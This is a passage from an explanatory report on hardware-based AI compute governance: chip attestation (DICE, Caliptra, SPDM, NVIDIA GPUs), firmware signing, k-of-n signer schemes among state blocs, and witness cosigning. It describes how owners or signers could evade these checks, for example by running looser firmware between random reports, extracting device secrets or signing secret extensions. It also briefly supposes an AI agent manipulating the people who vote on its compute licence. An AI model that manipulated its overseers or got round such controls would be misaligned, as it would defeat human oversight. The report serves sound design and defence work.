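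S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(code₁))

Each layer can then do the same for the one above it, using its own secret in place of the device secret:

Sₙ₊₁ = HMAC(Sₙ, H(codeₙ₊₁))

A layer's secret is the seed for its key pair, so the same secret always gives the same keys. The layer below signs a certificate that contains the public key and the hash of the code that will hold the private key. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, the lower layer then erases its own private key before the next layer takes over. The chip's maker signs the lowest certificate at the factory, so a verifier can start from the maker's public key and check each certificate up to the top.

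A toy chip shows what happens after an update. Its device secret is 37. To derive each layer's secret, it squares the current secret, adds the next layer's hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, instead of using HMAC. The first layer is a loader with the hash 12, so its secret is the remainder of 37² + 12 = 1,381, which is 68. Above the loader are the firmware that runs a use meter and a small program that sends reports. The maker then corrects a mistake in the meter firmware, which changes that layer's hash from 55 to 20.

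| Layer | Hash of its code | Secret before the update | Secret after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | 12 | 68 | 68 |
| Meter firmware | 55, then 20 | 33 | 99 |
| Reporting program | 8 | 87 | 12 |

The reporting program's code hasn't changed, but its secret and keys have, because they depend on everything beneath it. So a report signed with the new key must come from a chip with the corrected meter. If the owner had edited the meter instead, the keys would also have changed, but the loader's certificate would show a hash the regulator didn't recognise. Anyone could guess a toy secret by trying all 101 possibilities, but a real one is hundreds of bits long.

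If a layer leaks its secret, an attacker can impersonate that version of the code on that chip. A patch gives the chip new keys because the patched code has a different hash. The leaked keys still work for the old version, so the regulator would also have to stop accepting reports from that version. An update cannot fix a leak of the device secret itself.

The standard makes an exception for the bottom layer, which the maker can update without the chip measuring the change. The Trusted Computing Group accepts that users must take these updates on trust. A regulator could therefore receive the same report before and after the maker changed the code that all the other layers depend on. To rule this out, the regulator would have to require a bottom layer that nobody can change after manufacture, which the standard also allows.

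### Caliptra: an open design

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, has a fixed bottom layer in ROM. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification, version 2.1, the ROM starts by deriving two identities that don't depend on firmware. One comes from the device secret, which the chip's maker sets. The other also includes random bits that the owner can burn into fuses at its own site to protect against anyone who copied the secret in the supply chain.

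The ROM only then checks the firmware's signatures and mixes the measurements into a third identity. This separation would be useful to a regulator because the lowest identity stays the same for the life of the chip and can serve as its entry in a register, while the third changes with the firmware and shows which version is running.

The third identity covers more than the code. The ROM also records the firmware's security version, the minimum version in the fuses (the field Petrie wanted), the keys that signed the firmware, whether debugging is on, and whether someone has burned the fuse that disables rollback protection.

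Caliptra keeps this record in two registers. The ROM clears the "current" register at every firmware update, so it describes only the firmware running now. The "journey" register keeps accumulating across updates until the chip fully restarts. If an owner switched to a looser version and back without a full restart, the journey register would still reflect the switch, even though the current register might look normal.

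If keys changed at every update, corrected firmware might be unable to read the encrypted running total that a use meter had saved under the old firmware. Caliptra avoids this by deriving a separate series of keys, one for each security version. If the highest possible version is 32, the ROM starts from a secret and applies a one-way function 22 times (32 minus 10) to get version 10's key, and 23 times to get version 9's. Version 10 can therefore apply the function once more to its own key to get version 9's key and read the old total. Version 9 can't reverse the function, so an owner who goes back to it can't decrypt anything that version 10 saved.

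Caliptra is a small block within a larger chip. The larger chip has to hash its own code and send the hashes to Caliptra, and CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to store and sign them. A governance feature would probably run in the code outside Caliptra, so its hash would be only as reliable as the part of the chip that computed it. A regulator would have to examine that part as well as Caliptra.

### SPDM: how a verifier asks

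A verifier and a chip need an agreed set of messages. Most data-centre hardware uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry association DMTF. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4. The protocol became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

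In a typical exchange, the verifier requests and checks the device's certificates. It then sends a nonce and asks for the measurements. The device returns them with a signature that also covers the nonce, so an owner can't answer with an old report. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a guide for one of the company's networking processors, specifies a 32-byte nonce.

SPDM also works for the chips that connect accelerators. NVIDIA supports it on its NVLink 6 switch and on its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, though in the older version 1.1. A regulator enforcing a networking limit could therefore check the devices that carry the traffic as well as the accelerators. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*, the ConnectX-8 reports its firmware version, a hash of its replaceable firmware and a separate hash of its configuration. If designers stored a limit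 as a setting, the configuration hash could reveal a change to it even when the code stayed the same.

### Attestation on NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA built GPU attestation for confidential computing, which lets customers rent a server without the operator being able to read their data. Like a regulator, the customer wants proof about a chip in someone else's building.

NVIDIA publishes few details of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it for the H100 by intercepting messages between the driver and the chip and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents and public statements. At start-up, the boot ROM of a security processor on the GPU checks that processor's firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks this firmware. The security processor then checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, the controller that manages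 the GPU.

The controller's firmware comes with the NVIDIA driver on the host computer, and the driver loads it each time the GPU starts. This makes updates easy. It also lets the owner change the firmware, within the limits of rollback protection, by installing another driver and restarting, so a regulator would want a new report after every restart.

The GPU derives its signing key by mixing a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware, on the same principle as DICE. To check a GPU, a verifier goes through these steps:

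1. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the top one with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. It checks each signature and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the attestation report, which contains 64 measurement records, and checks the signature.
4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference hashes for those versions and compares them with the measurements.

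*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell systems, the GPU releases the keys for a confidential session only after its attestation passes. A licence issuer could similarly withhold the next licence until the chip's report matches an approved firmware version.

The word "driver" in these reports is misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user says attestation still passed after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explains that the GPU measures its fuses, the firmware in its flash memory and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the host's main processor. Checking the driver requires attestation from the main processor. NVIDIA's mining limiter depended partly on the driver, so GPU attestation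 alone would not have shown whether someone had changed the driver's part of the limiter.

| | Caliptra | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | ROM; device secret in fuses | Boot ROMs; device identity key in fuses |
| Updatable | First mutable code; runtime firmware | Firmware in flash memory; firmware loaded by the driver |
| Needs a separate check | Whether the larger chip measured its own code correctly | The driver on the host computer |

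### Reference hashes after an update

A regulator can't interpret a hash without a list that connects it to a release. NVIDIA generates this list, called a Reference Integrity Manifest, whenever it builds a new driver or a new version of the GPU's flash firmware. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows that each file contains the product, the version, a 384-bit hash for each measurement and NVIDIA's signature. A verifier requests the file by name from an NVIDIA server. The name for one H100 driver, for example, ends in "GH100_535.104.05".

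After an update, the chip reports the new version and the verifier downloads the new file. A regulator would also have to keep its own list of the rules each version enforces. If it wanted all chips to move from version 13 to version 14, it could accept both for a few weeks and then stop accepting version 13.

Reference files can also be wrong or incomplete. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by burning fuses that permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. The repair changed the GPUs' measurements, but the reference values for several driver versions did not account for the change. According to an NVIDIA advisory, the repaired GPUs could fail attestation even though nobody had tampered with them, until their owners installed a newer driver.

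If licences had depended on attestation, owners could have lost the use of working chips because of an approved repair. NVIDIA suggested that customers refer to its advisory when explaining the failures to their security teams. A regulator would find that explanation harder to accept, because an owner who had tampered with a chip could offer it too. To distinguish tampering from an approved repair, the regulator would need to see which measurements had changed, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't show.

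NVIDIA makes the chips, signs the firmware, publishes the reference hashes and runs a service that compares them. An outsider can run the comparison independently but still relies on NVIDIA's hashes. If NVIDIA signed a special version for one customer and published matching hashes, that version would pass the comparison. A public log of signed releases would make this harder to hide. But to find out what a release does, a regulator would need the source code and a way to confirm that compiling it produces the published hash. Caliptra's source code is public, but the source code for most of NVIDIA's GPU firmware is not.

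### The limits of a matching report

A match shows which code loaded, but not whether that code is sound, so a chip running a faulty version that its maker signed by mistake will still pass attestation. Gu and colleagues found subtler weaknesses in an H100 running NVIDIA's own firmware. Someone who controlled the host could alter unencrypted information about commands on their way to the GPU, and so repeat, reorder or drop some of them. Checking the firmware against NVIDIA's reference hashes would not have revealed this, because NVIDIA had released that version.

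The code can also change after the chip measures it. An attacker who exploits a flaw while the firmware is running may alter it in memory, and the recorded hash will still match the original version. Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), a draft for public comment, includes a flag that shows the verifier when a device doesn't measure code again after loading it, but the flag doesn't detect or prevent changes to that code.

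A nonce shows that a report is new, but not what the chip was running an hour earlier. If the rollback counter allows it, an owner could run version 14 for the weekly report and version 13 for the rest of the week. Raising the counter is the surest remedy. Otherwise the regulator can ask for reports at random times. If the owner uses the looser version for a fraction f of the time, the chance that k random requests all miss it is:

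(1 − f)ᵏ

With f at 10% and 30 requests, the chance is about 4%. This works only if the chip has to answer faster than its owner can restart it with the approved version. A data centre that has no outside connection and exchanges messages by hand could not meet such a deadline. Caliptra's journey register would not help either, because a full restart clears it.

A regulator can learn nothing from a chip that never reports, which may be broken, switched off, in storage or in another country. Suppose a regulator has a register of 100,000 chips and receives 99,000 valid reports. It knows a good deal about those chips but nothing about the other 1,000, which are the ones most likely to be breaking the rules. Confidential computing doesn't address this problem, because a customer whose server fails to attest can simply take the work elsewhere. Gu and colleagues note that it makes no promise to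 keep a system available. A regulator needs a register of every chip and some consequence for failing to report, such as an inspection or a licence that expires.

Attestation also depends on the chip's owner being unable to extract the device secret. An owner who extracted it could derive the keys for any approved firmware version and sign false reports on an ordinary computer, while the chip ran whatever firmware the owner could get it to accept. In 2025 researchers showed that attackers with physical access could undermine attestation on widely used server hardware. Gu and colleagues treat the most sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its connections, as outside the system's protection. They add that such attacks are difficult and could easily destroy the chip.

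Each chip has its own secret, so an owner who wanted to hide 10,000 registered chips would have to extract 10,000 secrets. A regulator that noticed the same identity in reports from two places could have that identity's certificate revoked. The Trusted Computing Group's draft also allows a single revocation to cover every certificate that contains a particular firmware measurement, so an issuer could reject a flawed version on all chips at once. But someone has to discover the theft of a secret before the chip's certificate can be revoked for it, and an owner who uses a stolen secret carefully may leave no sign of the theft.

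The maker's own keys would be even more useful to an attacker, who could sign certificates for chips that don't exist and fake reports of perfect compliance from them. The maker may also have kept copies of the device secrets, since DICE allows the maker to know them. A verifier can't tell from a chip's messages whether the factory handled these keys properly. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges that part of the trust in any attestation system has to come from design reviews, audits of manufacturing and physical security.

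## Who may sign an update

Attestation can show that a chip is running firmware with a valid signature, but not whether anyone should have signed it. An update signer is a person or body whose signature makes a chip accept new firmware or rules. The signer can weaken a governance feature, tighten it or stop the chip. If the feature is hardwired, the regulator and the owner have to trust the designer and the factory, and they can check the result by opening a sample of chips. They also have to trust the signer if the feature is updatable, for as long as the chip accepts updates.

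A regulator, or a rival state that has joined an agreement, worries that someone will secretly loosen the rules on some chips, while the chips' owner worries that someone will tighten them without good reason or shut the chips down. Any signing arrangement has to deal with both fears, and easing one can make the other worse.

### How signing goes wrong

Thieves can steal a signing key. In May 2023 the computer maker MSI acknowledged a breach that exposed many of its private keys publicly. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports leaked firmware signing keys for 57 products and leaked keys for 166 products that use Boot Guard, Intel's form of secure boot. Boot Guard stores the hash of a root public key in fuses, so the maker can't change a machine's root key after selling it. According to Binarly, revoking such a key can take years or be impossible by design. Anyone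 with the leaked keys could sign malicious firmware, though Binarly found no malicious changes in the firmware on MSI's website.

Keys can also leak without being stolen. In October 2025 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, warned that the laptop maker Clevo had accidentally included its Boot Guard private keys in a public update package. Clevo reportedly withdrew the package, but had not announced a remedy for the machines that relied on those keys.

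The usual defence is to give different keys different jobs. In a draft advisory, ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a root key that authorises other keys and an operational key that signs the releases. If someone steals the operational key, the root key's holder can authorise a new one. The root key is needed so rarely that its holder can keep it offline. But an attacker may not need either key. ENISA cites the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders inserted malicious code into a software company's build system, and customers received it in properly signed updates.

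An insider can abuse access that an employer granted for good reasons. Ronald Harris worked for the Nevada Gaming Control Board, the state's gambling regulator, whose agents used laptops to check that slot machines worked correctly. Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* reports that Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops that installed code on the machines agents connected them to. The code paid a jackpot when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots but did not know the full amount. Harris had no signing key, but his case resembles the misuse of one because he used the regulator's own inspection tool to alter the machines it was supposed to check.

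Governments can compel an honest signer. On 16 February 2016 the FBI invoked the All Writs Act of 1789 to demand that Apple write a special version of the iPhone's operating system. *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (Ford, 2016) explains that the FBI wanted help decrypting a phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone would accept only software that Apple had signed. *A Message to Our Customers* (Apple, 2016) says the company had complied with valid subpoenas and search warrants but considered this software "too dangerous to create". The government dropped the case that March after someone else unlocked the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the government could force a company to sign.

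Apple published that demand, but a government may also make one in secret. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* recalls that in 2025 the British government secretly demanded access to Apple's encrypted cloud storage, and that Apple switched the feature off in the UK instead of complying. A chipmaker given a similar order might not be able to switch off a governance feature that the law required.

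Honest mistakes are probably more common than any of these. NVIDIA made one when it released a driver without its mining limit. Another involved 3mdeb, which develops firmware for NovaCustom's laptops. NovaCustom keeps the production signing key, but in October 2025 a release engineer published a file signed with a temporary test key because its name resembled the right file's. According to 3mdeb's *Dasharo TrustRoot Ephemeral Key Incident* (2025), customers who then used a tool to lock their laptops to NovaCustom's key may have burned the test key's hash into the fuses instead. 3mdeb had already deleted the private half of the test key, so nobody can sign an update for a laptop locked to it, and the only full repair is a new motherboard. Keeping the production key at a separate company protected the key but did not stop someone from publishing the wrong file.

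Cancelling a faulty update quickly limits the damage only if few devices have already installed it. On 13 November 2023 the electric-car maker Rivian sent out an update that disabled the central screens of its vehicles. InsideEVs quotes the company's explanation that a "fat finger" had released the wrong build with the wrong security certificates. Rivian cancelled the update within two hours, but its filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists 1,463 vehicles that may already have installed it.

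### Approval by k of n signers

To avoid relying on one signer, Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept an update only if at least k of n listed parties have signed it. Their procedure for the guarantee processor works like this:

1. The processor computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It goes through the attached signatures and skips any from a party that is not on its list.
3. It skips a second signature from a party it has already counted.
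4. It checks each remaining signature against the hash, using that party's public key.
5. It accepts the firmware once k different parties have passed. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the firmware.

A thief now needs k keys, but more signers also have to be available and willing. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief during the chips' lifetime and, separately, a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when the chips urgently need a repair.

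| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves can forge an update | Chance that an urgent repair stalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

On these numbers, requiring 2 of 3 signatures makes both forgery and delay less likely than relying on a single signer. Requiring 3 of 3 nearly eliminates forgery but makes delay almost three times as likely. The calculation assumes that the signers fail independently. If all three keep their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose them all. The procedure also checks only how many keys were used, not who controls them. A government that can compel two of the three signers has as much power under 2 of 3 as it would have by compelling a single signer in a one-signer system, so the signers should answer to different courts.

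Extra signatures do less against sabotage and mistakes. In an attack like the one on SolarWinds, every signer could approve the malicious code if each signed the file without checking it. If an update needs k of n signatures, at least n − k + 1 signers would have to examine the source code, compile it themselves, compare the hash with that of the proposed release and refuse to sign if the two differed. If fewer refused, the others could still supply the k signatures needed to release it. These checks take staff and time, and they require the chipmaker to show its source code to outsiders.

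Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority of signers to replace the whole system but a smaller majority to change a parameter within a set range. With five signers, for example, any three could set a networking limit between 400 and 600 gigabytes per second, while new code would need four. The chip can check whether a number lies within a range, but it can't determine whether new code is a minor correction or a complete change of policy, so all new code has to meet the higher requirement. The choice of range also matters, because if three signers could set the limit to zero, they could shut the chips down.

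An update can also change the list of signers or the number of signatures needed. Under a plain 2-of-3 rule, two parties could sign an update that removes the third, then control the system without it. Designers should require the most signatures for changes to the signing rule. Otherwise, a group with too few signatures for another kind of update could first lower the number that update needs.

Most proposals have governments, regulators or companies as signers. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) instead lets people affected by a deployed AI agent decide whether it receives a signed compute licence. Its formula favours broad support over wealth: five supporters who each contribute 4 units count for (5 × √4)² = 100, while one opponent who contributes 36 counts for 36. An agent needs a larger margin to start than to continue. The scheme excludes agents that could cause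 catastrophic or irreversible harm. The paper does not settle how to stop an agent from manipulating the people who vote on it.

### Three blocs, two rules

Under an international agreement, large states or groups of states might sign the updates. Suppose blocs A, B and C each hold one signing key, and B relies on a type of AI chip that the others hardly use.

If two of three signatures are enough, A and C can sign a ruleset that halves the speed of B's chips. B cannot block it, and once the current firmware expires, B must accept the new rules or lose the use of its chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might collude this way over a political disagreement, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. A and C could also sign a looser ruleset for their own use and hide it from B.

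If all three blocs must sign an update (3 of 3), B can refuse the slower speed, but it can also refuse a rule that A and C urgently want against a dangerous way of training models. The bloc most willing to take risks then decides how much risk everyone takes. B can also ask for something in return for its signature.

| | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can impose a rule on the others | Any two blocs | Nobody |
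| Who can block a rule | Any two blocs together | Any one bloc |
| Who can sign a secret looser version | Any two blocs | Only all three together |

If a chip requires k of n signatures, k signers can impose a rule and n − k + 1 can block one by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie say a veto takes n − k votes, which is one too few. For a 2-of-3 requirement their formula gives one vote, but one refusal still leaves the two signatures that the chip needs.

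States could also have different numbers of votes. If A and B have two votes each, C has one, and an update needs four of the five, two votes are enough to block it. A and B therefore each have a veto, C has none, and A and B together can impose any rule on C. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto in some form, and they would give smaller states a stake in the process by letting them act together as one approver. A state might accept having no veto if it was unsure which state a future majority would turn against, because the same majority could restrain a rival that became too powerful.

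The power to disable chips can follow a different rule from the power to change firmware. Aarne and Petrie describe usage licences that are valid if any one of several major states signs them. If three states could each issue licences, all three would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. This protects owners well, but it also means any one state could keep a rule-breaker's chips running.

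### When the signers disagree

Requiring everyone's approval is dangerous if firmware expires. Suppose each release lasts three months and all three blocs must sign the next one. If they haven't agreed by then, every chip locks, including those in hospitals and banks. A bloc that cares less about a shutdown can extract concessions from the others as the deadline approaches. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one party has secretly found a way to bypass the feature on its own chips. By refusing to sign anything, it could disable everyone else's chips while its own kept working.

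Their main remedy is to let a smaller group extend the life of the current firmware without changing any rules. But a group could also use this power to escape a new rule. Suppose all three blocs agree on a stricter release, and A then secretly signs an extension of the old one for some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer release exists.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can let every chip lock | Who can secretly keep the old rules |
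|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Only all three blocs together | Any one bloc |
| 2 of 3 | Any two blocs | Any two blocs |
| 3 of 3 | Any one bloc | Only all three blocs together |

With three blocs, the number needed to cause a lockout and the number needed for a secret extension always add up to four, or n + 1 for n blocs. Each additional required signature means that a secret extension takes one more bloc and a lockout takes one fewer. If two of the three blocs must sign, two blocs can still threaten to let the chips lock unless the third meets their demands. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if the two blocs used it to demand greater safety or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

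Other safeguards address the secret extension itself. Chips could attest to their firmware version, and rollback protection could stop them from going back to the old release after installing the new one. But a government could claim some chips were lost in transit, move them to a secret data centre and never install the new release.

A more ambitious safeguard would keep each signer's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs. If A's published signatures were numbered 41 and 43, the other blocs would see that 42 was missing and could ask about it. The processor could also refuse to sign conflicting releases or extensions. The safeguard works only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can show a signature to prove that a party signed an update, but proving that it did not sign one would probably require hardware-backed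 evidence from every device that holds the key. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the numbering scheme to further research.

States could instead accept the veto. If advanced AI may endanger everyone, there is a case for allowing its development only while every major power consents. But a veto over all AI chips would also stop uses that nobody considers dangerous. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest applying it to chips for research and development, while chips that run existing systems fall back on a baseline ruleset. This would require chips to distinguish research from ordinary use. The veto would still favour a party that had already defeated the feature on its own chips.

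Expiry doesn't have to lock a device. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC with expired certificates still runs its applications and installs most updates, but can't receive new protections for the earliest stage of start-up. This is sensible for a PC because its owner wants those protections. On an AI chip with a governance feature, the same approach would remove the deadlock, but updates could no longer be forced, so an owner could keep the old rules indefinitely.

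### Making secret updates public

Many of these abuses depend on secrecy. A bloc that openly extended old firmware would face protests and perhaps retaliation, and a company known to have a special version for a favoured customer would have to explain it.

A public log is a list of releases that anyone can read and the operator can only add to. It can use a running hash like the one in measured boot, so that outsiders notice if the operator removes an entry. On its own, a log does little against a determined signer, who can leave a secret version out. It becomes much stronger if the chip refuses any firmware without proof that it is in the log.

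Witness cosigning provides such a proof. In his post, first published on a blog run by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Ford pointed out that a single party normally holds the key used to sign every software image a device will accept. Under his proposal, the maker would also send each release to independent witnesses in different countries, who would each record it publicly and add a signature. *Decentralized cosigning*, a mailing-list message, quotes his description of the check, in which the device looks for the maker's signature and those of "a threshold number of the designated witnesses". The proof is included with the file, so a chip with no internet connection could check it too.

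Witnesses confirm only that they have seen a release. They don't approve its contents, so their job is quicker than that of the k-of-n signers, and there can be many more of them. With 20 witnesses and a threshold of 15, someone would have to corrupt 15 of them to keep an update secret. But any six could block an update by refusing to confirm it, so designers should choose witnesses with no reason to do that.

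*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) argues that witness cosigning discourages key theft, because a stolen key is of little use for acting in secret. The same reasoning applies to compelling a signer. If iPhones had required witnesses, the FBI's special version would have become public before the phone accepted it. A bloc's secret extension would also become public, provided that the chips required witness signatures for extensions as well as new firmware. The chips would also have to require them for usage licences, since a signer could loosen a limit through a licence without changing the firmware.

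Publication has limits, some of which Ford acknowledged. Boing Boing's *Using distributed code-signatures to make it much harder to order secret backdoors* (2016) reports that cosigning can't stop an undercover employee from hiding a deliberate flaw in an ordinary release, or a government from openly ordering a backdoor in every device. A state could also bribe, coerce or hack enough witnesses, though the article says this would probably come to light eventually.

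A log of hashes can't show outsiders what an AI chip's secret firmware does. Publishing the firmware would help them, but it would also help attackers, who could compare the new version with the old one, find the flaw it fixed, and exploit it on chips that hadn't yet been updated. The maker could publish the hash at once and the code some weeks later. None of this helps if the chip can't recognise a forged signature, as AMD's processors couldn't.

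### Why the owner's consent is not enough

Some phones protect their users from a corrupt or coerced signer by requiring the user's consent to an update. Google (2018) describes this protection on the Pixel 2, whose security module guards the keys to the user's data. Google worried that people with access to its signing keys could be coerced or deceived, so the module won't upgrade the firmware that checks the user's password unless someone enters the correct password. Someone refurbishing a returned phone can force an upgrade, but this erases the secrets that decrypt the user's data, so a thief with the phone and a properly signed malicious update couldn't read the data.

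A phone's security module protects the phone's user, whereas a governance feature on a chip restricts the chip's owner. Requiring the owner's consent would therefore be harmless for updates that loosen the rules, but it would let the owner block any update meant to tighten them.

An AI chip could still borrow part of Google's design by accepting an update without its owner's consent, but only after erasing the owner's models, data and keys from its memory. A signer could then tighten the rules or stop the chip, but could not use a new release to read what was already on it. The owner would lose some work, though not much if the data centre saved regular copies elsewhere. The chip would also have to report the new firmware version before the owner loaded more data, so that the owner could decide whether to trust that version.

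### China's questions about the H20

A foreign buyer shares other owners' fears and also worries that the signer may answer to a hostile government. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over its H20 chip. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation of their "backdoor safety risks". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) adds that NVIDIA had to submit proof, under laws on network security, data security and personal information.

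The regulator's public statement relied largely on what Americans had said. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking on exported chips and unnamed US experts who considered tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. CPO Magazine noted that no public evidence supported the accusation, which NVIDIA denied. Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work.

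Fear of a foreign signer may not have been the only reason. China also wanted to support its own chipmakers and was in a trade dispute with the United States, so it is unclear how much the security concern mattered. Still, the episode shows that a government will raise the concern about a chip with no known governance feature.

The concern also has some technical basis. NVIDIA signs the H20's firmware, so an inspection that found no off-switch in 2025 could not rule one out in a later release. For now, a Chinese data centre can protect itself by not installing that release. A governance feature that forced updates would remove this protection, and buyers in China could then reasonably regard the signer as able to switch off their chips.

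China might accept such a feature if it held one of the required signatures. That could be a normal condition of joining an arms-control agreement. It makes little sense for export controls, because the United States would be giving China a veto over rules aimed at China. A US-controlled update key may therefore suit chips that buyers can't get elsewhere, but it gives those buyers a reason to develop their own chips.

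A state with its own signature might still not trust a foreign-made processor to check signatures correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors on each chip and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Two rival blocs would each design and make one of the processors. Each processor would block any backdoor in the other, and countries outside both blocs could trust the chip as long as they didn't expect the two blocs to collude. The extra processor might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs, and either could stop the chips by making its own processor give a different output.

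## A small fixed core that enforces updatable rules

A chip designer can hardwire part of a governance feature and leave the rest updatable. A small core in silicon checks, loads and enforces rules that arrive as signed firmware. The owner can't remove the core, and whoever signs the firmware can still correct a bad rule.

A designer can decide which components belong in the core by asking whether a later update could reliably undo the damage from a bad replacement. A bad threshold does harm until the next release, but a bad signature check could let the owner refuse every later release or load unsigned code, so the signature check belongs in the core.

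### What the core has to contain

Five parts need to be permanent for this reason:

- The first start-up code runs before any check can take place. If an owner could replace it, the new code could skip all the checks that follow.
- The device identity ties each licence and report to one chip. If an update could copy it to other chips, a single licence could run all of them.
- The signature check decides which code the chip accepts, so everything loaded later depends on it.
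- The rollback counter has to change its value, but if an update could lower it, old releases with known flaws would become usable again.
- The power to halt the chip gives the rules their force. The chip should start in a stopped state and run only while the core permits it. As *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out, an owner could block any message that told a running chip to stop.

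The thresholds, the list of signers and the code that interprets meter readings can stay outside the core, where a later release can correct them. They still need protection from the owner.

### IBM's layered coprocessor

IBM engineers faced much the same choice in the 1990s with the IBM 4758, a small computer on a plug-in card inside a tamper-sensing package. Customers in banking and other fields used it to run sensitive programs on machines they didn't fully trust. The card went on sale in August 1997 and had to withstand an attacker who physically possessed it. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) describes its four layers.

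| Layer | Contents | Memory | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic self-tests and a small loader | ROM | Nobody |
| 1 | Other self-tests, public-key cryptography and attestation | Flash | IBM |
| 2 | Operating system | Flash | The layer's owner |
| 3 | Application | Flash | The layer's owner |

IBM put most of the security code in flash so that it could fix problems on cards already sold. The ROM loader could do only a few things, such as create the card's initial secret and accept a signed replacement for layer 1. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) explains that cryptographic code is complex and keeps changing, so IBM had to be able to update it, even when the installed version didn't work at all.

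They assumed that any rewritable software on the card might behave as badly as possible. If a flaw in the operating system exposes the card's private key, IBM can issue a patch, and the card can sign a receipt saying the patch was installed. But the receipt doesn't prove that it was, because an attacker who copied the key earlier could have signed the receipt.

IBM therefore added locks in separate circuits. A lock counter rises as the card starts up and can't fall until the next reset. Each rise closes off more memory, so by the time the operating system runs, it can't read the card's private key or rewrite the code beneath it. The team had considered having trusted code unlock memory with a password, but doubted that it could hide the password from bad code. It also rejected circuits that would recognise trusted code as it ran, because they would have been too complicated.

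The card could replace its keys while keeping a permanent identity. It could create a new key pair, sign the new public key with the old private key, and then delete the old private key. IBM therefore did not have to rely forever on one key length or signature scheme. An AI chip could use the same method to keep its place in a regulator's register while changing its keys.

*Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues) describes how the card earned the first certificate at the highest level of FIPS 140-1, a US government standard for cryptographic devices. According to IBM (1998), the validated module consisted of the hardware and the two lowest layers, so developers had to submit only their own software for evaluation. A regulator could similarly have experts examine a chip's core once and review each new ruleset separately.

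The engineers also regretted freezing the hardware before they had finished designing the security software, because they had to fix the number of locks and the memory each one protected without knowing what the software would need. Dyer and colleagues admit that they did not always keep things simple, and that the card offered more security options than customers seemed to need. Designers of a governance core would find it even harder to fix the hardware in advance, because they would have to prepare for rules that nobody had written yet.

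### From adaptive governance to flexHEG

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* applied a similar idea to AI chips, proposing "on-chip governance mechanisms" that could serve as a platform for "adaptive governance". The security module in its example design permanently requires current firmware and, where the law mandates one, a current licence. The firmware contains the limits themselves, so an ordinary update could apply a change in export rules to the chips.

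The most detailed version of the compromise is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it, published in April 2025. The design seals one or more AI chips in an enclosure with a guarantee processor, which monitors their activity and checks it against the current ruleset. The processor can block work that breaks the rules, or only sign statements about the work for others to check. Every party to an agreement would be able to inspect the processor's design and code.

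### A processor on the data path

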